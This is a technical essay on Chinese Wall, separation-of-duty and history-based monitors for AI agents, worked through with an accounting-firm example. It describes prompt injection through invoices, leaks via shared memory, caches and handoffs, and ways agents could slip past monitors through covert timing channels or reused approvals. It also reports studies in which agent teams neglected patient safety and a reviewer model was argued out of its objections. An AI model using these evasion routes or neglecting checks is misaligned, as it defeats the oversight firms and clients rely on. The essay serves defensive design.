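Saved memory carries information from one session to another. In an example from *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026), an agent helps a scientist with crystallography experiments and saves the successful methods to her research group's shared playbook. A colleague later asks what the group is doing, and the colleague's agent, which never opened the scientist's files, reveals her unpublished work by summarizing the playbook.

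*AgentKernel* (2026) labels each item in memory separately and keeps memory private to one agent unless someone explicitly shares it. It rejects the simplest remedy, which is to combine the labels of everything in memory and apply the result to the whole session, because the session would end up with the most restrictive label and most of its memory would be unusable. With separate labels, a monitor could give an assistant working for Northbank its notes on Northbank and on general tax law, and withhold those on Southbank. Each new note, even one that looks harmless, would need the combined label of everything in the context when the agent wrote it. So would a summary, since removing a bank's name from it doesn't sanitize it.

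Access through a shared cache is harder to detect. To save work, a server can store the internal state that a language model computes while processing a text, then reload it later. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) describes a test of whether this state can cross between two clients with valid credentials for the same server. The researchers put a secret in the first client's session, save its state and try to restore it as the second client. If this worked at the accounting firm, a Southbank assistant could start with Northbank's forecasts already in its context, and its trace would not show a read.

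A parent agent can also pass on information through its instructions. Suppose the parent has read Northbank's forecasts and tells a sub-agent to check whether Southbank also expects to lose less than 2% of its loans. The sub-agent can infer from "also" that Northbank expects losses below 2%. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving agents only the information they may pass on, and testing for leaks in handoffs and in what agents write to memory. It also suggests letting agents work with placeholders, which trusted software replaces with real values only where it has permission to output them. The assistant could use a placeholder to write Northbank a letter without seeing its account balance, but it couldn't give advice that depends on the balance.

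Training can expose an agent to a client's information before its first session. Sandhu notes that a person who has learned about a company elsewhere should start with a label that reflects that knowledge. By the same reasoning, if the firm trains a model on Northbank's old files, every instance of that model should start with Northbank's label.

### What counts as the same subject

Two instances of one language model with separate contexts and memories share only what the model learned in training, so the firm can treat them as different subjects even though they have the same name and abilities. If the firm copies an instance along with its context, the copy has read everything the original has, so it needs the same label.

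A new session is a new subject only if it starts without the old context and memory. Even then, if Ana opens one session for Northbank and another for Southbank, she has read about both banks, although each assistant has read about only one. Brewer and Nash warned about this case, with processes instead of sessions. Monitors that keep history for only one session can't detect it. In AWS's *Temporal policies*, for example, the caller supplies the session's identifier.

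The system also has to keep the history through changes that don't clear the agent's context. The design in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) keeps the complete record of allowed actions when an agent receives new permissions or switches interfaces. If the assistant reads Northbank's file through a tool and then opens a web browser, the wall should still apply.

A sub-agent should start with the label of whatever its parent sends it, and the parent's label should rise when the sub-agent returns a result. Suppose a parent sends one sub-agent to each bank. Both sub-agents obey the read rule, but the second result would raise the parent's label to SYSHIGH, so the monitor has to withhold that result.

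A monitor that checks each agent separately will miss information passing between agents. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) describes a firm in which one agent can read inside information about a deal and another can message the trading desk. Each action is permitted, and even a complete list of the actions doesn't show whether the information got from the first agent to the second. To show this, the record must also trace where each piece of text came from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, a system whose rules can trace information from one agent to another.

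The Chinese Wall's write rule needs less detail because it treats everything an agent writes after reading Northbank's file as if it might contain Northbank's secrets. Nobody has to work out what influenced the language model, but the monitor also blocks many messages that contain no secrets.

### The accounting assistant in two designs

Suppose the firm first uses one long-lived assistant for all its staff and treats it as a single subject under Brewer and Nash's rules. Emailing a client or saving a document in the client's folder counts as a write to that client's dataset. In the second design, each client has its own isolated instance, and the monitor also records which clients each employee has worked on. Ben, another accountant, hasn't yet seen either bank's files.

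| Request, in order | One long-lived assistant | One instance per client |
|---|---|---|
| Ana reads Northbank's forecasts | Allow | Allow |
| Ana saves a report for Northbank | Allow | Allow |
| Ana reads Miller's payroll | Allow | Allow |
| Ana saves Miller's tax return | Refuse | Allow |
| Ana corrects Northbank's report | Refuse | Allow |
| Ben reads Southbank's forecasts | Refuse | Allow |
| Ana reads Southbank's forecasts | Refuse | Refuse |

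The long-lived assistant becomes read-only as soon as it opens a second client's file. It also can't help Ben with Southbank, because Ana used it for Northbank first. It can still compare Miller's with Northbank and show Ana the answer on her screen, but it can't save the answer in either client's folder.

Clearing the assistant's memory between clients would restore its ability to write, but the assistant would then effectively be a series of separate instances. The firm could instead ignore the write rule and trust the assistant as it trusts Ana, but Sandhu's argument for trusting consultants doesn't cover the assistant. A prompt injection can turn an honest employee's assistant into the Trojan horse that the write rule is meant to stop.

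The free choice under the read rule is also riskier when an agent makes it. An analyst will probably think before choosing which bank to work for, but an agent may open a file just to see whether it's useful. If the long-lived assistant opens Southbank's forecasts while working on something else, it can no longer read Northbank's. An attacker could cause this with an injected instruction, without stealing anything. Capozucca and colleagues suggest warning the user before a read that would take away write access, and the monitor could also warn the user before an agent's first read in any conflict-of-interest class.

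Isolated instances avoid most of these problems. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) argues for them on the grounds that human firms have to rely on training and sanctions to maintain Chinese walls, whereas an agent with no technical access to a document can't consult it, whatever its instructions. That is true of direct access, but the firm still has to close off shared memory, caches and messages between instances.

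The firm loses any work that needs several clients' data at once. Northbank's instance can't detect that a supplier has sent the same suspicious invoice to Miller's, and it can't reuse a method that another instance learned unless someone has checked that the method reveals nothing about the other client. No single client's instance has the data to answer Ana's question about which clients might buy a pension, but a separate list of contacts and services may be enough.

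To compare two companies that don't compete, the firm could start a temporary instance with both labels, as Sandhu's lattice allows. This instance could save its work in an internal file labelled for both clients, but couldn't email either of them. Before the firm sends Northbank a conclusion from that file, a person has to decide that the conclusion contains nothing confidential about Miller's.

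Agents also shift the burden of Brewer and Nash's minimum number of subjects to the people who review the agents' work. The firm can easily start a second instance for Southbank, but someone has to read what it produces. With two competing banks, the firm still needs two accountants on opposite sides of the wall, and a manager who reviews both accounts sees both banks' information.

### Few implementations and tests

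No one appears to have published an implementation or test of Brewer and Nash's complete rules for AI agents. The read rule is easy to program, and *A decidable policy language for history-based transaction monitoring* (2009) expresses it as a formula about a user's past accesses. The nearest pattern in a current product is an example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, where whichever of two actions runs first blocks the other for two minutes. The same approach could separate two competing banks, but the block would need to last much longer.

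Some products separate fixed groups of people. *Control 1.22*, part of an independent guide for financial firms, explains how to apply Microsoft's Information Barriers to its Copilot assistant and other agents so that they don't pass content between, for example, investment bankers and traders. These barriers depend on a person's department, so they lack the free first choice that distinguishes Brewer and Nash's model. They also have a documented limitation, so *Control 2.4*, from the same guide, advises firms to switch off the agent for Microsoft Teams channels wherever a barrier applies.

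Law firms have a similar need. Harvey, a company that sells AI to lawyers, argues that software has to enforce their ethical walls because a supervisor can't keep up with an agent. A junior lawyer may review 30 to 50 documents a day, while an agent can process hundreds in minutes. Harvey has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and its argument isn't evidence that any particular wall works.

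*Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) reports the closest experiment, which tested agents from different departments on workflows that crossed departmental boundaries. Agents that knew only their own department's information broke the rules in 14% to 98% of cases. The researchers compared them with a conventional program that had the sensitivity and owner of every type of data and a table of which departments could share it. The results support giving the monitor a wider view than any one agent has. But the table was fixed in advance, so the experiment didn't test whether a system could build walls as agents chose their clients.

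Privacy benchmarks cover parts of the problem. *AgentLeak* (2026) defines seven channels through which a group of agents can leak data, including internal ones, but its large-scale experiments concentrate on three. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy research, found no benchmark that follows a value from a database into an agent's memory and then to another agent. A proper test of a Chinese Wall would have to trace data along that route between two competing clients and measure how much legitimate work the wall prevented.

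## Separation of duty between agents and people

Separation of duty limits how much of a sensitive task one party may carry out, whereas a Chinese Wall limits whose data a party may read. Saltzer and Schroeder call separation of duty "separation of privilege". A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people, organisations or programs can hold the keys. No single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to open it.

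Clark and Wilson made separation of duty central to commercial computer security in 1987. Their example is a purchase in which staff order goods, check the invoice against the order, confirm that the right goods arrived, and authorise payment. Splitting these steps between people makes fraud harder. It also helps keep the records accurate, because a computer can't check the warehouse itself and relies on different people to confirm different facts. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, suggest requiring at least three people for the whole purchase and forbidding whoever placed the order from authorising payment.

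An approving agent that reads only the drafting agent's database entry would technically comply with a separation-of-duty rule, but it could not verify that the goods arrived.

### One payment under several rules

Suppose the accounting firm's manager, Carla, normally approves the payments that Ana drafts, and the firm wants Ana to cover for Carla. *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) classifies the rules the firm could use.

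Static separation never lets one person hold both roles. Simple dynamic separation lets Ana hold both but not use them at the same time. Nash and Poland proposed object-based separation after studying a commercial product for securing financial transactions. It lets Ana use both roles but not act twice on the same payment. History-based separation lets her perform several steps on the same payment, but not all of them.

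| Ana's request after drafting payment 1 | Static | Simple dynamic | Object-based | History-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a typo in payment 1 | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Allow |
| Approve payment 2, which Ben drafted | Refuse | Allow, after switching roles | Allow | Allow |
| Approve payment 1 | Refuse | Allow, after switching roles | Refuse | Refuse |

Simple dynamic separation does not stop one person from both drafting and approving a payment, which is what the firm needs. It only prevents her from using both roles in the same session, so Ana can draft a payment in the morning and approve it after lunch. An agent could do the same in seconds by ending one session and starting another. Li and colleagues argue that such rules serve least privilege rather than separation of duty.

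Simon and Zurko consider static separation too rigid for real organisations, where people often have good reasons to hold both roles. They also list operational separation, which prohibits one person from holding roles that together cover every action in a task. If the task has only two steps, this has the same effect as static separation.

A history rule needs a record of who did what to which item. Simon and Zurko describe it as a three-dimensional matrix, which adds actions to the Chinese Wall's record of subjects and objects. Let $H(u,a,p)$ be 1 if person $u$ has performed action $a$ on payment $p$, and 0 otherwise. The firm's rule is that $u$ may approve $p$ only if

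$$H(u,\text{draft},p)=0 \quad\text{and}\quad H(u',\text{draft},p)=1 \text{ for some } u' \neq u.$$

The second condition ensures that someone has drafted the payment before anyone approves it.

For longer tasks, the firm has to name the pair of steps it wants to separate. If Ben checks the bank details as a third step, a rule that only bars one person from performing every step would let Ana both draft and approve the payment. The firm should also count any change to a payment as drafting. Otherwise Carla could alter the payee on Ana's draft and approve her own change.

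The record must also persist after a session ends, because someone may approve on Thursday what an assistant drafted on Monday. Simon and Zurko credit Sandhu with a notation that solves this by attaching the required steps to the object and recording there who performed each one.

### Why exclusive roles can fail

Many companies enforce static separation by declaring two roles mutually exclusive, so that nobody can belong to both. Li and colleagues point out that this is only a mechanism, and that it may not achieve the policy. Suppose a task needs the set of permissions $P$ and the policy requires at least $k$ people. If $\mathrm{perm}(u)$ is the set of permissions that person $u$ holds, the policy is

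$$P \not\subseteq \bigcup_{u \in U} \mathrm{perm}(u) \quad \text{for every group } U \text{ of } k-1 \text{ people}.$$

Making roles mutually exclusive does not guarantee this condition, because the condition concerns permissions rather than roles. If the firm makes "drafter" and "approver" exclusive but later creates a "month-end" role with both tools, everyone in the new role can pay suppliers alone, and the system reports no violation. According to Li and colleagues, Kuhn showed in *Mutual Exclusion of Roles as Means of Implementing Separation of Duty* that exclusive roles work for two-person policies if no other role may contain a permission belonging to either exclusive role.

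Separation of duty can fail over time even when the condition holds at every moment. In Li and colleagues' example, Bob places an order, then loses his permission to order and gains permission to authorise payments. He never holds both permissions at once, but he can now authorise payment for his own order. To prevent this, the company has to close open orders before changing his permissions, or keep a history for them.

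Checking whether exclusion rules guarantee a policy is also hard in general. Li and colleagues prove that it is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every large case. They add that it can be translated into a standard logic problem that existing software handles well in practice. A firm with only two payment tools can check each person directly.

Agents also make the check harder because people can act through them. If Ana can tell a second agent to approve a payment, $\mathrm{perm}(\text{Ana})$ has to include that agent's permissions as well as her own.

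### Tasks that nobody can finish

Separation rules can also block legitimate work. Suppose one person must draft a payment, a second must check the bank details and a third must approve it. Ana and Ben may draft, only Ben may check, and only Carla may approve. If Ben drafts the payment, he breaks no rule, but nobody else may check it. The payment can go ahead only if Ana drafts it.

Li and colleagues describe earlier research on testing for this problem, known as consistency checking. Let $A(s)$ be the people allowed to perform step $s$, and $D$ the pairs of steps that different people must perform. The task can be completed if there is an assignment $f$ of people to steps such that

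$$f(s) \in A(s) \text{ for every } s, \qquad f(s) \neq f(s') \text{ for every } (s,s') \in D.$$

The monitor should repeat this test before each step, not just run it once when the firm writes the rules. Here the initial test would succeed because Ana could draft the payment, but Ben could still cause a dead end by drafting it himself. The monitor should allow Ben's draft only if someone else could finish the task. It also has to know who is away, because the payment will wait as long as Carla is on holiday.

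Agents can cause dead ends by accident. If the monitor counts an assistant's actions as its owner's, Ben's assistant could draft a batch of payments overnight and leave Ben unable to check any of them in the morning.

### What makes two agents different parties

Simon and Zurko require the separation to be between users, not just principals, so a system should group all the identities that belong to one person. By that standard, two assistants that work for Ana count as one party, because she could steal money by instructing one to draft a transfer and the other to approve it.

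Giving the agents different owners protects against a dishonest employee, but other failures need other kinds of separation. Separate credentials let the monitor tell the agents apart, but achieve little if the drafting agent can get the approving agent's approval just by asking for it. Separate contexts help against prompt injection, provided that the malicious text doesn't reach both agents. An approver that reads the same invoice may follow the same injected instruction, so it is safer to give it only the payee, account and amount, along with the firm's own record of the supplier.

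Using different models should help with accidental errors if the models make different ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two large sets of multiple-choice results. In one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In the other, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

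Using models from different companies made only a modest difference. Two models from the same company agreed on errors about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies in the first set, and 7 points more often in the second, after allowing for other factors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A model grading weaker models tended to overrate them, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it made the same mistake.

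*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, whereas earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. Some of the correlation comes from events that would have surprised anyone, and the human figures come from different sets of questions, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

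A simple calculation shows why this matters. If a drafter and an approver each miss a bad invoice with probability $p$, and their mistakes have correlation $\rho$, the probability that both miss it is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

If each party misses 10% of bad invoices ($p = 0.1$) and their errors are independent, both miss 1%. At a correlation of 0.2, both miss 2.8%, and at 0.77 both miss 7.9%, so the second check catches little of what the first missed. The 0.77 figure isn't a reliable estimate for payments, since quizzes and forecasts are different work and the models tested are no longer current. But the evidence is strong enough that a firm shouldn't assume two models are independent until it has tested them on its own invoices.

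### Agents that leave the checking to others

A second agent may also check less carefully because it is part of a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient below $1,000. The two goals couldn't both be met, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

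With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. How a model behaves on its own therefore doesn't predict how a team of its copies will behave.

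The sepsis teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it harmed patients, or fix it after noticing. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, because agents kept to their assigned parts of the work and left the overall result to others. The explanation fits the recommender less well, because there the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

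Review by other agents was not a reliable remedy. The researchers tried dedicated reviewers, coders who reviewed one another, and review by the manager. They also told reviewers to test the safety of the whole system and to send back unsafe work. The best remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and put one coder in charge of meeting them, with power to change any file.

That remedy fits poorly with separation of duty because it lets one agent both change any file and decide whether the result is acceptable. A payment approver should have the same responsibility for the whole result but only the power to refuse. The failed reviews suggest that this limit may make the approver less effective, though checking an account number against a supplier record is much easier than judging part of a medical program. The tests covered only Claude models and involved no attackers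 or permissions, so they are better evidence about carelessness than about fraud.

### An agent, a gate, an executor and an auditor

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) built and tested a system with four roles. A planner drafts an action, a policy gate decides whether to allow it, an executor carries it out, and an auditor reviews the record on a schedule. The gate uses fixed rules, not a language model. Jing assumes that an attacker completely controls the agent but can't change the gate, the rules or the record.

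The agent can submit an ordinary command or a structured request that names an operation and its exact file paths. With a structured request, the gate doesn't have to interpret command syntax, in which the same forbidden file can appear under many names. Each approval can be used only once, and it covers only the exact bytes that the executor will run, so an agent can't get a harmless script approved and then replace its contents.

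The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to disguise a dangerous operation, 31 attacks that tamper with or reuse an approval, and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file. Jing compared eight versions of the system, five of which are in this table. The attack figures cover the 117 disguised operations that could run.

| Version | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks refused |
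|---|---|---|
| No control | 98.3% | 0% |
| Fixed rules applied to commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full four-role system | 30.8% | 0% |
| With a final check of the bytes | 30.8% | 0% |
| With an operating-system sandbox as well | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The final drop, from 30.8% to 7.7%, came from the sandbox, which limits what a program can access regardless of who approved it. So the main result is only partly evidence for separating duties. The attacks on approvals provide more direct evidence, because checking the bytes just before execution raised the share of these attacks that the system blocked from 61% to 90%.

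The 7.7% also comes from a model of the sandbox. When Jing ran attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that gave a usable result (7.6%) had an effect. The two rates are close, but the five attacks weren't the ones the model had predicted. One of them deleted a file on another drive, which the sandbox should have prevented. In a separate comparison, removing the real sandbox let through 45 of 88 attacks that it had stopped.

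In all six false denials, the sandbox blocked a task that the gate had approved, because the two had different rules about where the agent could write. A firm could probably prevent many of these denials by giving both the same list of folders. The deployed version also allowed 23% of the openly dangerous operations, so the low success rate of disguised attacks doesn't mean that the policy is complete.

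For comparison, Jing used three language models as the gate, with instructions to require approval for anything dangerous. They let through 90% to 100% of disguised attacks, and GPT-6 Astra let through all of them. These figures overstate the failure rate when a person answers confirmation requests, because Jing counted each request as permission, assuming the agent would approve it itself. That assumption is realistic for an unattended agent. The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer all five times in only 49% to 71% of cases.

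Testing exposed four bugs that the design review had missed. In the first, an approval covered the description of an action but not the file, and two of seven test attacks deleted a decoy file. The second let the agent reuse an old approval. The third made the system refuse legitimate requests, and these refusals looked like extra caution in the totals. The fourth lost up to 31% of records when eight processes wrote at once.

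Jing didn't test collusion between agents or whether an agent could persuade a human to approve something. The experiment shows that ordinary software can usefully check an agent's actions before they take effect, but it doesn't show whether a second agent can do the same.

### Separating writing from running, and staging from sending

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's software for running agents, where no party that can write an action may also authorise it. For example, an agent may edit a file of build instructions, but only a human can approve it. The approval records a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's exact contents, so any later edit cancels the approval.

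A company can also divide this work between two agents. A builder can write and compile a program but not run it. A runner can run the program but not change it, and can write only to a new output folder. An attacker who hijacks the runner therefore can't alter the program, and malicious code from a hijacked builder doesn't run until someone passes it on. Compiling can itself execute code, so the builder also needs a sandbox.

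L3M similarly splits the job of sending mail. An agent with the right permission can place a letter for another group of agents in its own outbox, but a separate service sends it, and only to destinations that a human has listed. This controls where a letter can go but not what it contains.

To limit the contents, Eisenach and colleagues propose giving private files to one agent and internet access to another. The private agent can send the researcher a question of fixed length, say $k$ bytes. Let $S$ be the private files, $M$ the question, $E$ everything the researcher sends out and $Z$ the public information. If the agents have no other way to communicate, then

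$$I(S;E \mid Z) \leq I(S;M \mid Z) \leq 8k \text{ bits},$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. However many websites the researcher visits, it can't reveal more about the files than the question contained. A 500-byte question can still hold 4,000 bits, which is plenty for a password or a bank balance. Agents could also signal through the timing or number of their messages, and L3M doesn't yet enforce a limit on the total.

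### A human approver or a second agent

L3M uses both a model and a human as approvers. A second model without tools reviews each risky call and rates it as safe or unsafe. The first agent can withdraw the call, find a safer way to do the work, or dispute the rating. A human decides only if the two still disagree.

Eisenach and colleagues tested this on 37 computing tasks, with Claude Opus 5 as the agent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer. Review added a median of 8.6 seconds and about 2.6 model calls to each reviewed call, and didn't significantly change how many tasks the agent completed. Only 2.4% of reviewed calls ended in a disagreement that would go to a human. This leaves people far fewer calls to check, which matters because people who have to approve everything soon stop reading closely.

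It's less clear whether the reviews were good. The reviewer objected to about a third of calls, but when the agent argued back, the reviewer withdrew its objection about nine times in ten. Those objections may have been false alarms, or the agent may have talked the reviewer out of sound ones. The tests contained no attacks that could distinguish the two. Both models also came from the same company, and a mistake they shared would never reach the human.

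A person is slower and may be away, and Jing's system treats an unanswered request as a refusal after a fixed time. But a person can phone the supplier, and text hidden in an invoice can't directly control what they do. People can still be persuaded, especially if they read only the agent's own explanation. Eisenach and colleagues warn that such an explanation can leave out where a value came from.

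For the accounting firm, a second agent is a reasonable way to catch errors in small payments to suppliers the firm already knows, as long as that agent has its own context and checks the firm's records. A person who doesn't control the drafting agent should review any payment that involves a new payee, a changed account or a large sum. The monitor should show that person the exact payee, account and amount in the outgoing payment, and the source of each, instead of the assistant's summary.

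## Deciding by past actions: what a monitor can and cannot enforce

The Chinese Wall and separation of duty each use past actions to prevent one kind of harm. Edjlali, Acharya and Chaudhary (1998), in *History-based Access Control for Mobile Code*, turned the idea into a general method, in which the system records what a program has asked for and checks that record before granting the next request. The paper was about web browsers, which had begun to download and run small programs from strangers. Browsers judged these programs mainly by where they came from. A program from an unknown source couldn't open any files, so a harmless text editor from a little-known company was useless. A program with a trusted signature might get access to everything, and a bug in it could then erase or leak the user's data.

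### Files or the network, but not both

One of their rules applies to programs regardless of origin. A program may read local files only if it has never opened a network connection, and may open a connection only if it has never read a local file. Suppose a downloaded editor reads the user's notes and then a letter. The system allows both reads but blocks the editor when it tries to contact its maker's website, because the editor could send the notes there. A news reader that connects first can keep using the network but can't open the notes.

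The system can apply this rule with just two yes-or-no flags, one for files and one for connections, rather than a full log. In Deeds, the researchers' implementation for Java, ten checks of this kind added less than 5% to the time it took to open and close files.

Another rule classifies programs by their behaviour. A program that connects to a remote site counts as a browser, one that opens the user's files as an editor, and one that starts other programs as a command shell. The program then gets only the rights of its class. The accounting firm could use the same method instead of asking the assistant to declare a purpose. Once the assistant opened a payroll file, the monitor would treat the session as tax work and withdraw the marketing tool. The assistant couldn't mislabel its purpose, but if it opened a file it didn't need early in the session, the monitor could restrict it to the wrong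 kind of work.

Limiting each program separately may not be enough. Edjlali and colleagues describe a hospital database with one table of procedures and their dates, and another of patients and their last visit dates. A program that read both could match the dates and work out who had which treatment. Even if each program could read only one table, a hostile website could supply two programs and combine the data they sent back. The researchers therefore also block network access for any program that has read either table. They store histories on disk so that an attacker can't split a forbidden sequence between programs that run one after another.

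Deeds attaches each history to a fingerprint of all the code a program can load, and it refuses to run programs that load more code while running. Two instances of one AI model would have the same fingerprint, so the firm has to attach the history to each instance's context and memory instead.

### Rights that shrink as code runs

Java and Microsoft's .NET used a different protection, called stack inspection. The call stack lists the pieces of code that have started and not yet finished. When code requests a sensitive operation, the system allows it only if every piece of code on the stack has the right to perform it. An untrusted program can't get a trusted library to delete a file, because the untrusted program is still on the stack while the library runs.

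*Access Control based on Execution History* (Abadi and Fournet, 2003) shows that stack inspection protects a library from its callers but not a program from the code it calls. In the paper's example, a trusted program asks a plug-in for the name of a temporary file, then deletes the file with that name. The plug-in returns the name of the password file. By the time the program tries to delete it, the plug-in has finished and left the stack, so the system finds only trusted code on the stack and allows the deletion.

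They propose that the system keep a set of current rights, $R$, and reduce it whenever a piece of code $c$ runs. If $S(c)$ is the set of rights that the system gave $c$ when loading it, then

$$R \leftarrow R \cap S(c).$$

Suppose the program may use the network and delete files, but the plug-in may only use the network.

| Step | Rights under stack inspection | Rights under the history rule |
|---|---|---|
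| The program starts | Network, delete | Network, delete |
| The plug-in runs | Network | Network |
| The program tries to delete the file | Network, delete | Network |

Under the history rule, the right to delete does not come back when the plug-in finishes, so the deletion fails. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann note that this approach is safe but may stop authorised code from running. Abadi and Fournet provide a way to restore lost rights, which they call Accept. Trusted code runs the plug-in, checks the result, and then explicitly takes back rights it had before. For example, the program could check that the returned name belongs to a file in the temporary folder. Because this step is explicit, auditors also know where to look and whom to blame if something goes wrong.

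An AI agent that has read a document is like the program that called the plug-in. The document does not appear in any list of running code, but it can influence everything the agent does next. Under the history rule, the accounting firm's assistant would lose its payment tools after reading a supplier's invoice. Ordinary software could then restore those tools if the account number on the invoice matches the firm's supplier record.

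However, the check protects the agent less than the program. The program's next instruction is fixed, so checking the file name is enough. But even if the account number is correct, an instruction injected elsewhere in the invoice could still affect the agent's later choices. The software should therefore restore only the right to make that one payment, to the payee and for the amount it has checked.

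### Rules that a monitor can enforce by refusing

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which rules a monitor can enforce. He considered monitors that follow a single run of a program step by step and stop the program when its next step would break a rule. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances.

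Schneider showed that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that forbid something bad from ever happening. Let $\hat{P}(\sigma)$ mean that run $\sigma$ obeys the rule, and let $\sigma[..i]$ be its first $i$ steps. The rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it satisfies

$$\neg \hat{P}(\sigma) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\; \forall \tau : \; \neg \hat{P}(\sigma[..i]\,\tau),$$

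where $\tau$ is any continuation. In other words, a violation happens at a definite step, and nothing the program does afterwards can undo it. Basin and colleagues (2012) note that history-based access control belongs to this class. The Chinese Wall's read rule is an example, because the violation happens when an analyst opens a competitor's file.

Schneider describes such rules with security automata, which are diagrams of states and the steps that lead from one to another. This one, adapted from his example, forbids email after the assistant has read a confidential file:

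```
         any call except              any call except
       a confidential read               an email
             ┌───┐                        ┌───┐
             │   v                        │   v
 start ──> [ CLEAR ] ─ confidential ─> [ EXPOSED ]
                           read
```

Suppose the assistant reads the public tax calendar, emails Miller's, reads Northbank's forecasts and tries to email Miller's again. The first two calls leave the monitor in CLEAR, and the third moves it to EXPOSED. EXPOSED has no outgoing arrow for an email, so the monitor blocks the fourth call, although it allowed an identical one earlier.

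Schneider's monitors end the run at this point. He adds that a monitor could instead notify the program and let it try something else, which wouldn't change the set of enforceable rules. Notification suits agents because the monitor can return the refusal as the result of the tool call.

An automaton enforces the intended rule only if its labels cover every action the rule is meant to cover. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some hidden deep inside it. For an agent, "email" would have to include calendar invitations, shared links, web requests with data in the address, and programs that the agent writes and runs. The agent must also be unable to reset the monitor's state to CLEAR.

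A firm can write separate automata for email and payments and run them side by side. The monitor then refuses any call that either automaton rejects. Schneider recommends splitting policies this way because one large policy is hard to understand.

### Duties and secrets

A monitor that can only refuse actions can't make anyone act. In Schneider's example, a customer pays for a service. An automaton can stop the seller from doing anything else before delivering the service, but a seller that stops working never breaks the automaton's rule. Similarly, the accounting firm might require the assistant to tell clients about every payment it makes. The assistant could always send the message later, so it never definitely breaks the rule at any particular step.

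A deadline makes it clear when a duty has been violated, but it doesn't let a monitor enforce the duty. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, yet a monitor can't enforce it by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. The firm would do better to turn its duty into a prohibition and block the next payment until the assistant has told the client about the last one.

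Secrecy is out of reach for a different reason. Suppose the assistant reads Northbank's forecasts and then advises Southbank to set aside 3% for bad loans. Whether this leaks anything depends on what the assistant would have advised if Northbank's forecasts had been different. Let $O(x,y)$ be what Southbank receives when Northbank's secret data is $x$ and all other inputs are $y$. Strict secrecy requires

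$$O(x,y) = O(x',y) \quad \text{for all } x, x' \text{ and } y.$$

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so for an assistant the probabilities of each output have to match across different runs. The monitor can't check this because it sees only one run. Testers could rerun the assistant with altered forecasts and check whether its advice changes, but they can't try every possible forecast.

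Schneider points out that a monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule, such as the ban on email after a confidential read, though this also blocks harmless messages. A monitor could guarantee secrecy by refusing every action, so an agent may never leak only because it does no work.

### Monitors that hold back or add actions

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied monitors that can also suppress a program's actions or insert new ones. They require such a monitor to be sound, meaning that whatever takes effect obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that the monitor doesn't change the effect of runs that already obey the rule.

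Monitors that can delay actions can enforce some duties, such as a rule that a program that does anything must eventually record an audit entry. A monitor that can only refuse actions has to block the program's first one, even if the program would have recorded the entry a moment later. The stronger monitor holds back each action while reporting to the program that it succeeded. When the program records the audit entry, the monitor releases all the actions at once. If the program never records the entry, none of the actions take effect. Databases use the same technique to ensure that either all the steps of a transaction happen or none do.

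The method works for rules called infinite renewal properties. Under such a rule, an endless run is valid exactly when there are infinitely many points at which everything so far complies. Every safety property is a rule of this kind. The monitor must also be able to check whether any finite run complies, and doing nothing must count as compliance.

Ligatti and colleagues show that a monitor can't enforce the apparently similar rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. A program could open a second resource before closing the first, a third before closing the second, and so on forever. It eventually closes each one, but at least one is always open, so the monitor can never safely release the actions. A monitor would have the same difficulty enforcing a rule that an accounting firm's assistant must eventually answer every client query, since a new query may always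 arrive before the assistant has answered the last.

A monitor can't postpone some actions while it decides whether to allow them. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a monitor that pretends to send an email and waits for the reply before deciding whether to send it. No reply can come until the email is sent. This limitation is more serious for agents than for many ordinary programs, because an agent chooses its next step from the results of the last one. A monitor can queue a drafted payment and return a reference number, but it can't return search results without running the search. It also can't insert an action on the agent's behalf if it lacks the necessary password or key.

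### How much of the trace to keep

The monitor for the email rule stores only its current state, but other rules need more history. Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, studied monitors that store the set of past events without their order. That set is enough to enforce the Chinese Wall policy and to sort programs into browsers, editors and shells.

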